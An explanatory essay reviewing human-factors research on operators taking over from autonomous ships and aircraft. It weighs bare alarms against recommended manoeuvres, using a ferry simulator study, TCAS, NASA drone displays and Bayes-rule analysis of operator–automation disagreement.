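The case for the warning depends mostly on the 12 people who had three ferries and 20 seconds to take over. Three of the four with a warning took over in time, and none of the eight without one did. If chance alone had decided which three of the 12 succeeded, the probability that all three were in the warned group would be 1 in 55. This is reasonable evidence that an alarm alone helps a busy operator who is short of time, but poor evidence of how much it helps, since one more failure among the four would have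 cut their success rate from 75 to 50 per cent.

The experiment shows almost nothing about the warning's effect on operators with a single ferry. Both operators who had the warning succeeded, as did three of the four without it.

A minute was clearly much better than 20 seconds, but the perfect scores at 60 seconds can't establish that a minute is enough. Even if the true failure rate were 19 per cent, 14 trials would all succeed about one time in 20. The experiment also concerns a small ferry that an operator can move with a joystick, and Cheng and colleagues say that other vessels and waterways would call for other time levels.

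The weaker p-values also call for caution because the researchers ran 25 tests, checking five factors against five outcomes. At a threshold of 0.05, one or two of these would come out significant by chance. Ten were significant, so the results are not all noise. But correcting for just the five tests of takeover time lowers the threshold to 0.01, which the warning's effect meets and task complexity's does not.

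### Reaching the controls in time and in good order

Cheng and colleagues measured takeover quality as well as timing. They counted a takeover as adequate if both boats were more than 15.4 metres (the two lengths combined) from the ferry at the switch. The estimated probability of an adequate takeover was 0.69 with 60 seconds and 0.20 with 20 seconds.

Nearly a third of takeovers with a full minute available were inadequate, although all were timely. Slow reactions are one possible reason, but the second boat is within 15.4 metres only during the last six seconds before impact. The distance rule also applies to the first boat, which the ferry has stopped to let pass. An operator who took control just as that boat passed would fail the rule despite having plenty of time to deal with the second boat, so the measure may partly reflect when people chose to act.

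The warning made operators take over sooner, but it had no significant effect on this distance or on how close the boats came during the manual manoeuvre. Available time and boredom affected both distances. Cheng and colleagues did find a significant relationship between the warning and whether operators said afterwards that they had a strategy for avoiding the collision, but this comes from interviews, in which people may overstate how much of a plan they had. The simulator results are roughly what one would expect from an alarm that proposes no action, though with so few trials the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

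Of the 22 operators who took control in time, three still had a collision. The published shares imply that only seven kept both boats more than 15.4 metres away throughout. Thirteen let one boat come closer, and two let both.

Having more time did not clearly help operators keep a comfortable distance from both boats. Four of the 14 operators with 60 seconds did so, compared with three of the eight who had 20 seconds and managed to take over. This comparison is unfair to the 60-second group because it leaves out the ten people in the 20-second group who reacted too late. Still, it suggests that an extra 40 seconds helps people take over in time more reliably than it helps them keep their distance from the boats.

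Watching for 30 minutes instead of 5 did not significantly lengthen takeover time, and six of the eight timely takeovers with 20 seconds came from people who had watched for 30 minutes. Veitch and colleagues report that a longer wait affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. The wait affected distances, so Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators a suitable activity to keep them alert. Thirty minutes is short compared with a watch at sea, and volunteers in a laboratory know that something is going to happen.

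### What the Bayesian network adds

Cheng and colleagues turned their results into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Safety analysts use these networks to estimate how likely a human error is in a given situation and to trace an error back to its probable causes. For autonomous ships, they have mostly relied on experts' guesses for the probabilities because there are hardly any accidents to count.

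The network has three layers. The bottom layer contains the factors, such as available time. The middle layer contains the measurements, such as takeover time and takeover quality. The top layer contains two assessments, one of how well the operator took over and one of how well the operator then steered. The researchers drew an arrow from a factor to a measurement only where the analysis of variance gave a p-value below 0.05. Experience had no significant effect on any measurement, so the network doesn't include it.

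They filled in the tables by counting. For a timely takeover with 20 seconds, three ferries and a warning, the probability is

P(timely | 20 seconds, three ferries, warning) = n / N = 3 / 4 = 0.75,

where N is the number of trials in that condition and n the number in which the operator took over in time.

The network can then combine conditions. To find the probability of a timely takeover with 20 seconds, when the other factors are equally likely to be at either level, it averages the four shares:

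(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

In the actual trials with 20 seconds, only 8 of 18 operators (0.44) took over in time. This raw figure is lower than the network's because eight of the 18 were in the worst condition and only two in the best. The network corrects for this imbalance by giving the four conditions equal weight, which is an advantage over counting successes. However, this also gives the two people in the best condition as much combined weight as the eight in the worst.

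By the same arithmetic, the model's probability that the takeover fails is 0.31 with three ferries and 0.06 with one ferry. It is also 0.31 without a warning and 0.06 with a warning. In this model, then, adding an alarm that offers no remedy reduces failures as much as taking away two ferries and some of the traffic. This result follows from the two shares of 0.75 in the table, each of which stands for only three successes and one failure.

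Reasoning backwards uses Bayes' rule. Suppose an operator has failed to take over in time, and nothing else is known about the trial. Over all eight conditions, weighted equally, the probability of such a failure is 0.1875. The probability that there was no warning is then

P(no warning | failure) = P(failure | no warning) × P(no warning) / P(failure) = 0.3125 × 0.5 / 0.1875 = 0.83.

Knowing that the operator failed considerably raises the probability that there was no warning, which was 0.5 before the failure. The probability that the operator had only 20 seconds rises to 1, because nobody with 60 seconds failed.

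Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which they assume that the operator failed both to take over and to steer safely afterwards. They get 0.75 for a missing warning and 0.85 for three ferries. The combination is odd because no single trial in the experiment could have contained both failures. A failed takeover means the boat hit the ferry before the operator had control, and Cheng and colleagues excluded those ten trials when they assessed the steering.

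The network also assigns probabilities of 0 or 1 based on small samples. All 14 operators with 60 seconds took over in time, so the model gives no chance of being late with 60 seconds. It likewise gives no chance of success with three ferries, 20 seconds and no warning, because all eight people in that condition failed. Analysts often avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which would change zero out of eight to 1 in 10 and two out of two to 3 in 4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that having so few data makes their probabilities uncertain, and plan to update the tables as more arrive. The network contains no evidence beyond the 32 trials, so for now it is most useful as a framework for others to fill with data from larger experiments.

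### A warning or a decision support system

The pre-warning described by Cheng and colleagues appears to correspond to what Veitch and colleagues call a "decision support system". Veitch and colleagues found that operators performed worse without it. The other four factors in the two papers match exactly, as do the number of participants and the levels of time and workload.

Decision support systems on a ship's bridge often propose a course, so a reader who knows only the system's name could take the finding as evidence that recommendations help. The description in Cheng and colleagues' paper supports only the narrower conclusion that a request to take over is better than silence. It does not show whether a recommended manoeuvre would be better still.

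The canal scenario would suit a direct test of whether adding a recommendation to the takeover request helps. A third group could receive the same request at the same moment, together with a proposal to reverse ten metres. If this group took over no sooner than people who received only the request, but kept farther from both boats, the recommendation would have helped them avoid the boats, which the request alone did not. A fourth group could receive a proposal that would move the ferry into the first boat's path, to test how many people accepted it.

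### Navigators and gamers

The experiment found practically no difference in average takeover time between navigators and gamers (p = 0.99 for experience), but this is not strong evidence that the two groups are equally good. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison has a good chance (about 80 per cent) of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. The experiment could therefore have missed a smaller advantage, which could still matter a great deal in a control room.

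The task also gave navigators little opportunity to use what they know. Eleven of the 16 held the highest class of Norwegian certificate, which has no tonnage limit. In the experiment they had to notice a boat on a screen, press a button and move an 8.4-metre ferry out of the way with a joystick. They didn't have to work out which of several ships should give way under the COLREGs, or judge how a loaded tanker would turn. Gamers spend much of their time watching screens and using similar controls, so the two groups' different strengths could have cancelled out. Cheng and colleagues suggest breaking experience down into knowledge of navigation, skill with interfaces and familiarity with automated equipment.

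Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 article with the same title, reported that skill affected performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that this favoured the gamers. The abstract published in 2024 instead concludes that both groups had transferable skills and neither excelled. This change of emphasis is not surprising, because with 32 participants spread over five factors, each combination includes only a handful of people. The safest reading is that experience at sea did not guarantee a faster takeover in this canal, which is too little to base a hiring policy on.

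### One vessel or three

The effect of supervising three ferries may be the finding that matters most directly to companies, which hope to save money by giving each operator several vessels. When operators had 20 seconds to take over, five of the six supervising one ferry did so in time, compared with three of the 12 supervising three. Veitch and colleagues also found that operators performed worse with three vessels.

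The extra ferries may not fully explain this, since the traffic also grew from fewer than ten boats to fifteen. Three ferries are not necessarily too many, because everyone supervising three took over in time when they had 60 seconds. The number of vessels a person can supervise seems to depend on how early the hazard becomes visible, which fits MUNIN's plan to give operators fewer ships in complex waters.

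A likely reason for the difference is the need to switch views. An operator with one ferry could stay in its main view throughout, while an operator with three had to move between them, judge whether each was in danger and decide which to deal with first. A warning would shorten that search, and it appears to have made the most difference with three ferries.

There is little other evidence. Christensen and colleagues, writing in December 2025, knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. A student thesis from Leiden, *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, also notes the lack of research on this question. Its 13 participants, divided into three groups, monitored one, three or six simulated vessels in four scenarios, three of which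 contained deliberate incidents. Groups of four or five can reveal problems with a display but are too small to establish how many vessels one person can handle.

### Beyond whether the alarm sounds

The NTNU experiment varied whether the alarm appeared, but not its content. Masters' recollections suggest that content matters too. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, nine masters said that the bridge alarm system had not helped them understand the situation in their most recent emergency call. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the most stressful calls, although masters must have handled many such encounters. Wróbel and colleagues think this may mean that junior officers called them too late. If so, even experienced people who get a detailed account from a colleague struggle when they have little time. This would agree with the large effect of available time in the ferry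 experiment.

More recent ship research has begun to vary what the operator learns about a planned manoeuvre. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested contrastive explanations, which say why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. Four experienced mariners with management-level deck officer certificates monitored a simulated collision-avoidance system and gave feedback on the explanations. The vessel was a fast 8-metre boat, there was no risk of running aground, and the system knew exactly where the other vessels were. The study was a first look at whether mariners find such explanations useful, so it did not measure whether people take over faster or more safely. Its system also had a manoeuvre to explain, whereas the ferry operators in Trondheim had only a yellow box and an approaching boat to go on.

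## Warning only or a recommended action: what direct comparisons found

The ferry experiment compared an alarm alone with no alarm. Designers who include an alarm must also decide whether it should recommend an action. A recommendation saves the operator from having to find a manoeuvre, but an operator who follows a wrong recommendation may end up worse off than one who heard only the alarm and worked out what to do.

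### The break-even reliability

Suppose a recommendation is right with probability r. When it is right, it improves the outcome by G compared with a bare alarm. When it is wrong, it worsens the outcome by L. The expected benefit of adding it is

rG − (1 − r)L.

This is positive when rG > (1 − r)L. Adding rL to both sides gives r(G + L) > L, so the recommendation pays when

r > L / (L + G).

If a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a right one does good, the system has to be right more than half the time for its recommendations to help overall. If a wrong one does nine times as much harm, the system has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

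Suppose, using invented figures, that operators who get only a bare alarm fail to keep a safe distance in 20 of every 100 encounters. With a right recommendation they fail in 5, and with a wrong one in 50. G is then 15 failures per 100 encounters and L is 30, so the recommendation reduces failures overall if r is above 30/45, or 0.67. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time would leave 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 failures per 100, less than half as many as the bare alarm. But 5 of those 9.5 would come from the 10 per cent of encounters with wrong recommendations. Accident investigators would see these failures repeatedly, but would not see the larger number that right recommendations had prevented.

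The formula treats G and L as fixed, but both depend on the available time. With plenty of time, the invented operators can find a manoeuvre themselves and check the advice, so they might fail in 6 encounters with a bare alarm, 4 with a right recommendation and 10 with a wrong one. G falls to 2 and L to 4, and the break-even stays at 0.67. The recommendation then changes fewer outcomes, but it has to be right just as often to be worth giving. Time pressure favours recommendations only if it raises G by a larger proportion than L.

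Operators who check the advice also change the sum. If they accept a right recommendation with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and otherwise do as well as with a bare alarm, the condition becomes

r > bL / (bL + aG).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the original figures give a break-even of 0.53. That break-even is optimistic, because an operator who studies a recommendation and then rejects it has less time left than one who started looking for a manoeuvre at once.

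Loss of skill has the opposite effect. An operator who has accepted good advice for years may be slower to find a manoeuvre when the advice is bad, so L can grow even if the software stays the same. The value of r also has to come from encounters where the operator needs help, because a program that handles every simple crossing correctly may still be unreliable in the crowded waters where most of the alarms sound.

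### When the advice is wrong

Icing is a good test of the trade-off because ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can call for opposite recoveries. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which showed them what to do. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate and whether the icing condition was familiar.

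Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. An inaccurate status display also did harm, but it left pilots to choose the action themselves, which gave them one more chance to notice that something was wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. That is stricter than the break-even formula, under which the aid only has to be right often enough. The stricter rule makes sense for a designer who does not know r, or who cares more about the worst flight than the average one. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

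Another experiment, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, mainly varied how often the automation was right, which was either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Eighteen participants decided which military units should engage which targets. They worked with information automation, which organised the relevant data, or with one of three forms of decision automation, which recommended engagements.

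When the automation was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more with decision automation than with information automation. At 60 per cent, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. A likely reason is that people relied more on the more reliable automation and so checked it less, which would mean that L rises with r.

This need not make a more reliable system worse overall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 makes operators trust the system more, so that L rises from 30 to 45 while G stays at 15. The expected benefit still doubles, from 6 to 12 failures avoided per 100 encounters. But each remaining error does more harm, and operators get fewer chances to learn what an error looks like.

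A bare alarm can also mislead. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, studied air traffic controllers using automation that helped detect conflicts between aircraft. With reliable automation, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With imperfect automation, their performance dropped significantly, and missed conflicts showed a marginal trend toward doing more damage than false alarms. The break-even formula leaves out this effect because it treats the bare alarm as a fixed baseline. If a faulty analysis produces both the alarm and the recommendation, L should include only the extra harm from the recommendation.

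### When the aid misses something

An operator can question a wrong recommendation, but if the automation handles every conflict for an hour and then misses one, nothing appears on the screen to prompt suspicion.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two aids in a simulated air traffic control task. One aid, given to 102 students, highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. The students judged whether each pair would pass too close and, if so, moved one aircraft to a different altitude. The other aid, given to another 102 students, resolved these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Over three half-hour sessions, each aid handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

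The students with the automatic resolver took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it had missed. The difference was moderate, a little under half a standard deviation, but 12 seconds is more than half the total time some of the ferry operators had. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they fixed, but students with the resolver trusted their aid considerably more. Keeping people involved in the decision also had a drawback, because students with the highlighting intervened more often when two aircraft were not in conflict.

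A plausible explanation is that the highlighting kept students practising the judgement they needed when it failed. They had to work out the future paths of each highlighted pair, whereas the other group could leave this to the resolver. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not test this directly.

The resolver also acted without asking instead of recommending an action, so its users did not have to read and approve a proposal. A system that recommends an action and waits for approval might keep people more alert. Because both aids failed silently, the experiment measured how people recover from a missed hazard and did not test how they resist bad advice.

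With either aid, the students' workload, fatigue and trust affected whether they fixed a missed conflict. On a ten-point scale, each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average made them 1.75 times less likely to fix it, and each one-point rise in fatigue made them 1.4 times less likely. A rise in trust made them more likely to fix it. An earlier experiment by the same team had found that rising trust slowed people down, but the new one did not reproduce that result, so it would be premature to build an alarm system that adjusts to how much the operator trusts it.

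A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments led Griffiths and colleagues to expect the resolver's users to be slower. The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment by how much of the work they took over, then compared that ranking with people's performance using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when people had to resume the task after a breakdown (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

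Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action, which is the step from a bare alarm to a recommendation. For these six, the figures were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

The second figure is less decisive than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also records only the direction of an effect, so a loss of two seconds can count as much as a loss of thirty. The six include both the icing experiment and the military targeting experiment, so the meta-analysis partly summarizes the same evidence. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

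Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a researcher who defended this line of work, doubt that anyone can use such laboratory data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They would rather study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from them. Their objection is partly justified for a remote operation centre, where the operator's other ships, the captain and the radio compete for attention. This is a reason to test a recommendation in the control room before relying on it, but the laboratory results are still a good guide to which failures to include in the test.

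### TCAS uses both forms in turn

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners first gives a warning alone and then, if necessary, recommends an action. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. If another aircraft becomes a possible threat, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and sees that aircraft highlighted on a display. This traffic advisory comes about 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude. It proposes no manoeuvre, and crews should not manoeuvre in response to it alone. They use it to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act.

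If the threat persists, a resolution advisory follows, typically 10 to 15 seconds after the traffic advisory would have begun. It gives a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb". The display marks the vertical speeds to avoid in red and the ones to fly in green. The software is designed on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds, so the pilot has no time to compare manoeuvres.

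Giving the traffic advisory before the resolution advisory suits the steps of a takeover. The traffic advisory gives the crew a few seconds to notice the threat and understand it. By the time the resolution advisory comes, choosing what to do is the step they have the least time for.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems also coordinate their resolution advisories, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. With only an alarm, both crews might decide to climb. Part of G therefore comes from the other aircraft doing the opposite, and that part is lost if either pilot does not follow the advisory. Ships have no equivalent link between their avoidance systems and rely on the COLREGs instead.

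Below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS gives only traffic advisories, not resolution advisories. A manoeuvre that is right at 30,000 feet could be disastrous close to a runway, so L is much larger there. Designers of ship systems could set a similar limit, for example by withholding recommended turns where the chart is unreliable.

### Three forms of display for drone pilots

A drone pilot on the ground, like a ship's operator ashore, depends on a screen to keep clear of traffic they cannot see. NASA researchers compared three types of display for this task. An informative display shows the traffic and raises alerts without recommending a response. A directive display recommends one manoeuvre. A suggestive display shows which headings or altitudes would be unsafe and leaves the pilot to choose among the rest.

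In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Fern, Rorie and colleagues, twelve military drone pilots flew with basic displays, which gave information only, and with advanced displays, which added a recommended manoeuvre, tools for testing other manoeuvres, and a countdown to the closest point of approach. From the alert to the upload of the final manoeuvre, pilots took an average of 41.8 seconds with the basic displays and 34.0 seconds with the advanced ones. The paper describes this as a gain of nearly 14 seconds, but its averages differ by 7.8 seconds.

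Most of the time saved with the advanced displays came after pilots had begun to enter a manoeuvre, a stage that took 22.1 seconds with the basic displays and 13.2 with the advanced ones. The advanced displays did not help pilots start sooner. Because they combined several aids, the experiment could not show which of them was responsible for the time saved.

In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, Rorie and Fern (2015) had nine pilots fly with four displays: information only, a planning tool for testing headings and altitudes, a single recommended manoeuvre, and the tool and recommendation together. The two displays with a recommendation cut the time pilots spent entering a manoeuvre by 46 to 70 per cent. The planning tool alone saved no time, because pilots used it to try out one option after another.

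Total response time was about a third shorter with a recommendation, but with only nine pilots the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The system had already entered the recommended manoeuvre into the autopilot controls, so a pilot who agreed with it only had to send it. Some of the time saved was therefore time that pilots would otherwise have spent typing. Pilots followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time.

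According to Rorie and Fern, the companion analysis by Santiago and Mueller (2015), *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System’s Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, found the fewest and least severe losses of separation when pilots had both the recommendation and the planning tool. Loss rates were highest with information only and with the planning tool alone. Yet pilots liked being able to test their own ideas, and the published abstract of *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots* reports that they preferred the planning tool to the recommendation, even though the recommendation made them faster.

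### Bands of headings to avoid

The next NASA experiment tested suggestive displays (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016, *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*). Sixteen military drone pilots flew one mission with each of four displays, meeting six to eight aircraft per mission. The researchers counted how often pilots failed to remain "well clear", the standard for safe separation.

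A loss of well clear happens long before a collision. It requires a predicted miss distance of less than 4,000 feet horizontally, a vertical separation of less than 450 feet, and a value below 35 seconds for a measure called modified tau. This has nothing to do with Kendall's tau. It approximates the time until the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other:

τ = (r² − D²) / (rv),

where r is here the distance between the aircraft, D is 4,000 feet and v is their closing speed. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots have a τ of 59 seconds. If nobody turns, τ falls to 35 seconds about 23 seconds later, when they are still about 3 miles apart.

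| Display | Help beyond traffic and alerts | Encounters ending in a loss of well clear | Total severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% | 34.4 |
| Vector planner | An arrow and altitude blocks that change colour as the pilot tests options | About 10% | 30.9 |
| Stratway+ | Coloured bands over every heading and altitude that would cause an alert | 6% | 18.8 |
| Omni Bands | The same, with the colour and pattern showing how serious the alert would be | 4% | 3.7 |

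The percentages exclude losses the pilot could not have prevented, such as when an aircraft turned towards the drone at the last moment. The severity score combines how close the aircraft came with how long they stayed too close. None of the losses became a near mid-air collision.

A patient pilot could get all the information in the bands from the vector planner, but the bands are always visible, so the pilot does not have to search for it. Some pilots watched a red band growing towards their current heading and had a manoeuvre ready when the alert sounded. Pilots also responded faster with the bands than with either of the other displays. The guidance in this experiment did not fill in the controls, so reduced typing cannot explain the faster responses.

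Mueller and colleagues recommend bands, with good evidence that they work better than the information-only display but weaker evidence that they work better than the vector planner. The difference between the planner and Stratway+ could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the difference between the planner and Omni Bands was only marginal (p = 0.09). If we allow for the six pairwise comparisons, the only clear result is that Omni Bands did better than information alone (p = 0.001).

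Extra time did not make up for missing guidance. When the first alert came 70 to 80 seconds before well clear was predicted to be lost, pilots with information only lost it in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays combined. Every ferry operator who had a minute took control in time, but taking control is easier than choosing a manoeuvre that keeps a good distance.

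Some of the losses with the information-only display happened after the pilot had avoided the other aircraft. The pilot turned back towards the planned route too soon and flew into the same conflict again. An alarm that stops when the danger eases doesn't indicate when it is safe to return to the route. The same could happen to a ship that turns to starboard to avoid another vessel and then resumes its course too soon.

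### Why the icing and drone results point in different directions

Sarter and Schroeder favoured displays that leave the choice of action to the pilot, while the NASA experiments supported displays that help with the choice. Reliability explains much of the difference. In their icing study, Sarter and Schroeder deliberately gave pilots inaccurate information and so could observe the harm it did, whereas the NASA researchers set out to test guidance that worked. Half the pilots in NASA's 2016 experiment saw traffic positions with modest sensor errors, which led to some unnecessary manoeuvres but did not increase losses of well clear. The NASA studies therefore measured G but provided little evidence about L.

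We can still work out the largest possible L. Moving from information only to Omni Bands reduced losses from about 20 to 4 per 100 encounters, so G is 16. If wrong guidance turned every encounter into a loss, L would be 80. The break-even accuracy is then 80/96, or 0.83. Even in this worst case, guidance this helpful would reduce total losses if it were right more than five times in six. However, the calculation counts all losses equally, and a pilot who follows wrong guidance towards the other aircraft could come much closer to it than one who turns too late.

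The task also matters because it affects how well the operator can check the automation's advice. A drone pilot can compare a band with the traffic symbols on the same screen and see roughly why it is there. A pilot in cloud can't see the ice on the tail in the same way, so a wrong command is harder to catch. A recommended turn at sea falls between the two, because radar lets the operator check only part of the reasoning behind it.

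Time pressure seems to explain less, because pilots in the NASA studies usually had more than a minute and help with the choice still made a large difference. The experiments that varied reliability did not also vary the time available, so they cannot show whether bad advice does more harm when people are rushed.

### What the standards adopted

RTCA, the American body that writes aviation standards, chose suggestive guidance for keeping drones well clear. Its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, calls for a display of bands marking the directions and altitudes that would lead to a loss of well clear, but does not require the system to pick a manoeuvre. In slides from a later NASA simulation, Monk (2020) describes two alerts that work with these bands. A corrective alert appears up to 60 seconds ahead and gives the pilot time to coordinate with air traffic control. A warning alert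 appears up to 30 seconds ahead and means the pilot should manoeuvre.

Suggestive guidance fits this division of time. A pilot who still has to agree a heading with a controller is better off with a range of safe headings than with a single one that the controller may refuse. A range also limits the effect of a small error, since a band a few degrees out still leaves most of the safe headings clear. A similar display for ships would have to account for the COLREGs as well as the geometry. Otherwise it might leave a turn to port unshaded because there was room for it, even where Rule 17 advises against one.

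The NASA experiments do not establish that bands are better than a single recommendation, because the 2015 studies tested recommendations and the 2016 study tested bands, with different pilots and alert settings. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. One system followed the ACAS Xu standard, from the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, and showed bands of headings to avoid. The other used the A* path-finding algorithm to recommend a route. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of encounters and gave their opinions at various stages on topics including transparency, risk and situation awareness. Because nobody was flying, the study can show which display pilots find easier to understand, but not which one gets an aircraft out of danger sooner.

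## How an operator judges who is right when the automation disagrees

A recommendation affects the ship only if the operator allows it to. An operator who disagrees has to judge whether they or the automation is more likely to be right, usually without time for a full check. The disagreement is evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give it.

### What a disagreement is worth as evidence

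Suppose an encounter offers two options, turning or holding course, and only one is right. The operator picks the right one 90 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

P(system right, operator wrong) = 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

P(operator right, system wrong) = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

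This happens in 14 of every 100 encounters. The probability that the system is right, given that they disagree, is

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.095 / 0.140 = 0.68.

So an operator who is right nine times in ten is still wrong in about two out of three disagreements. Whether to override also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Overriding makes sense if following a wrong recommendation would do more than 0.095/0.045, or 2.1, times as much harm as overriding a right one. An operator who fears that a recommended turn will run the ship aground can reasonably refuse it if refusing would cause only a short delay, even if the software is probably right.

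The 68 per cent also depends on the assumptions. The table shows who is right in a disagreement when those assumptions change. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption | System right | Operator right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options and independent errors | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| The same faulty radar misleads both in 4 of every 100 encounters | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Four options, only one of them right | 66% | 31% | 2% |
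| Four options in a difficult encounter, where the operator is right 60% of the time and the system 70% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| The operator has heard a radio message that the system lacks | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| The system is right only 60% of the time in this kind of encounter | 14% | 86% | 0% |

The operator is still right 90 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent, but the faulty radar now causes four of the operator's ten errors and four of the system's five. The two agree in those four encounters, so nothing prompts the operator to look again. They disagree only when one of them makes a mistake alone, which the system rarely does. When they agree, they are now both wrong 4.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.6 per cent. An operator who checks a recommended turn on the radar that produced it may repeat the radar's error, so a camera is a better check.

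With four possible manoeuvres, the operator and the system can each choose a different wrong one. This is rare when both are usually right, but in the difficult encounter both are wrong in about one disagreement in seven, if errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, as the table assumes. Finding a fault in the recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the operator's own plan is safe.

Information that only the operator has can reverse the odds. Suppose the other ship's master has announced a turn over the radio, which the software cannot interpret, and that such a message is ten times as likely when the operator's plan is right as when the system's is. The odds in the operator's favour were 0.045 to 0.095, or 0.47 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 4.7 to 1, or 83 per cent. Knowing the system's weak spots can also change the odds. If the software is right in only 60 per cent of encounters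 with fishing vessels, an operator who is still right in 90 per cent of them will be right in most of the disagreements. The system can also have information that the operator lacks, which mattered a great deal in the 2002 mid-air collision over Lake Constance.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Operators rarely know any of these percentages, so they have to judge by how much they trust the system and themselves. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept what automation proposes without checking it enough, which would explain the harm that inaccurate commands did in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. They may also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call disuse, and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

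A popular explanation for both is that people compare their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this on 80 students in Tel Aviv, using a mock quality control job. Each picture showed vertical bars whose length indicated, imperfectly, whether a product was faulty, and the student chose to reject the product or let it pass. Half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and they exchanged points for chances in a lottery.

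The students first judged 60 pictures alone. They then judged 200 with an aid that displayed "Sort out" or "Pass" one second after each picture appeared. The aid was right 90 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent for the other half. The researchers had adjusted the pictures so that people working alone would score between those two figures. Half the students in each group learned after every decision whether they had been right, which made four groups of 20. All the students had practised with feedback.

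The researchers measured performance by sensitivity, d′, which describes how well someone tells faulty products from good ones, regardless of any general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of faulty products that the person rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of good products that the person rejects. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The last column gives the share of right answers that d′ implies for someone who favors neither answer.

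| Who decided | d′ | Approximate share right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor aid alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with the poor aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| Students with the poor aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Students with the good aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Students with the good aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Good aid alone | 2.6 | 90% |

If the students' and aids' errors were independent, the good aid would have been right in about two-thirds of its disagreements with an unaided student, and the poor aid in about a third. Students should therefore have relied heavily on the good aid, but without feedback they used it too little and did not do significantly better than alone. Feedback brought them close to the aid's accuracy, but following the aid every time would still have been slightly better.

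Students did significantly worse with the poor aid than alone, so they must have given it too much weight. Feedback did not correct this. Tiredness could explain some of the drop, since everyone worked alone first and then did a much longer block, but it would not explain why students with the good aid and feedback improved so much.

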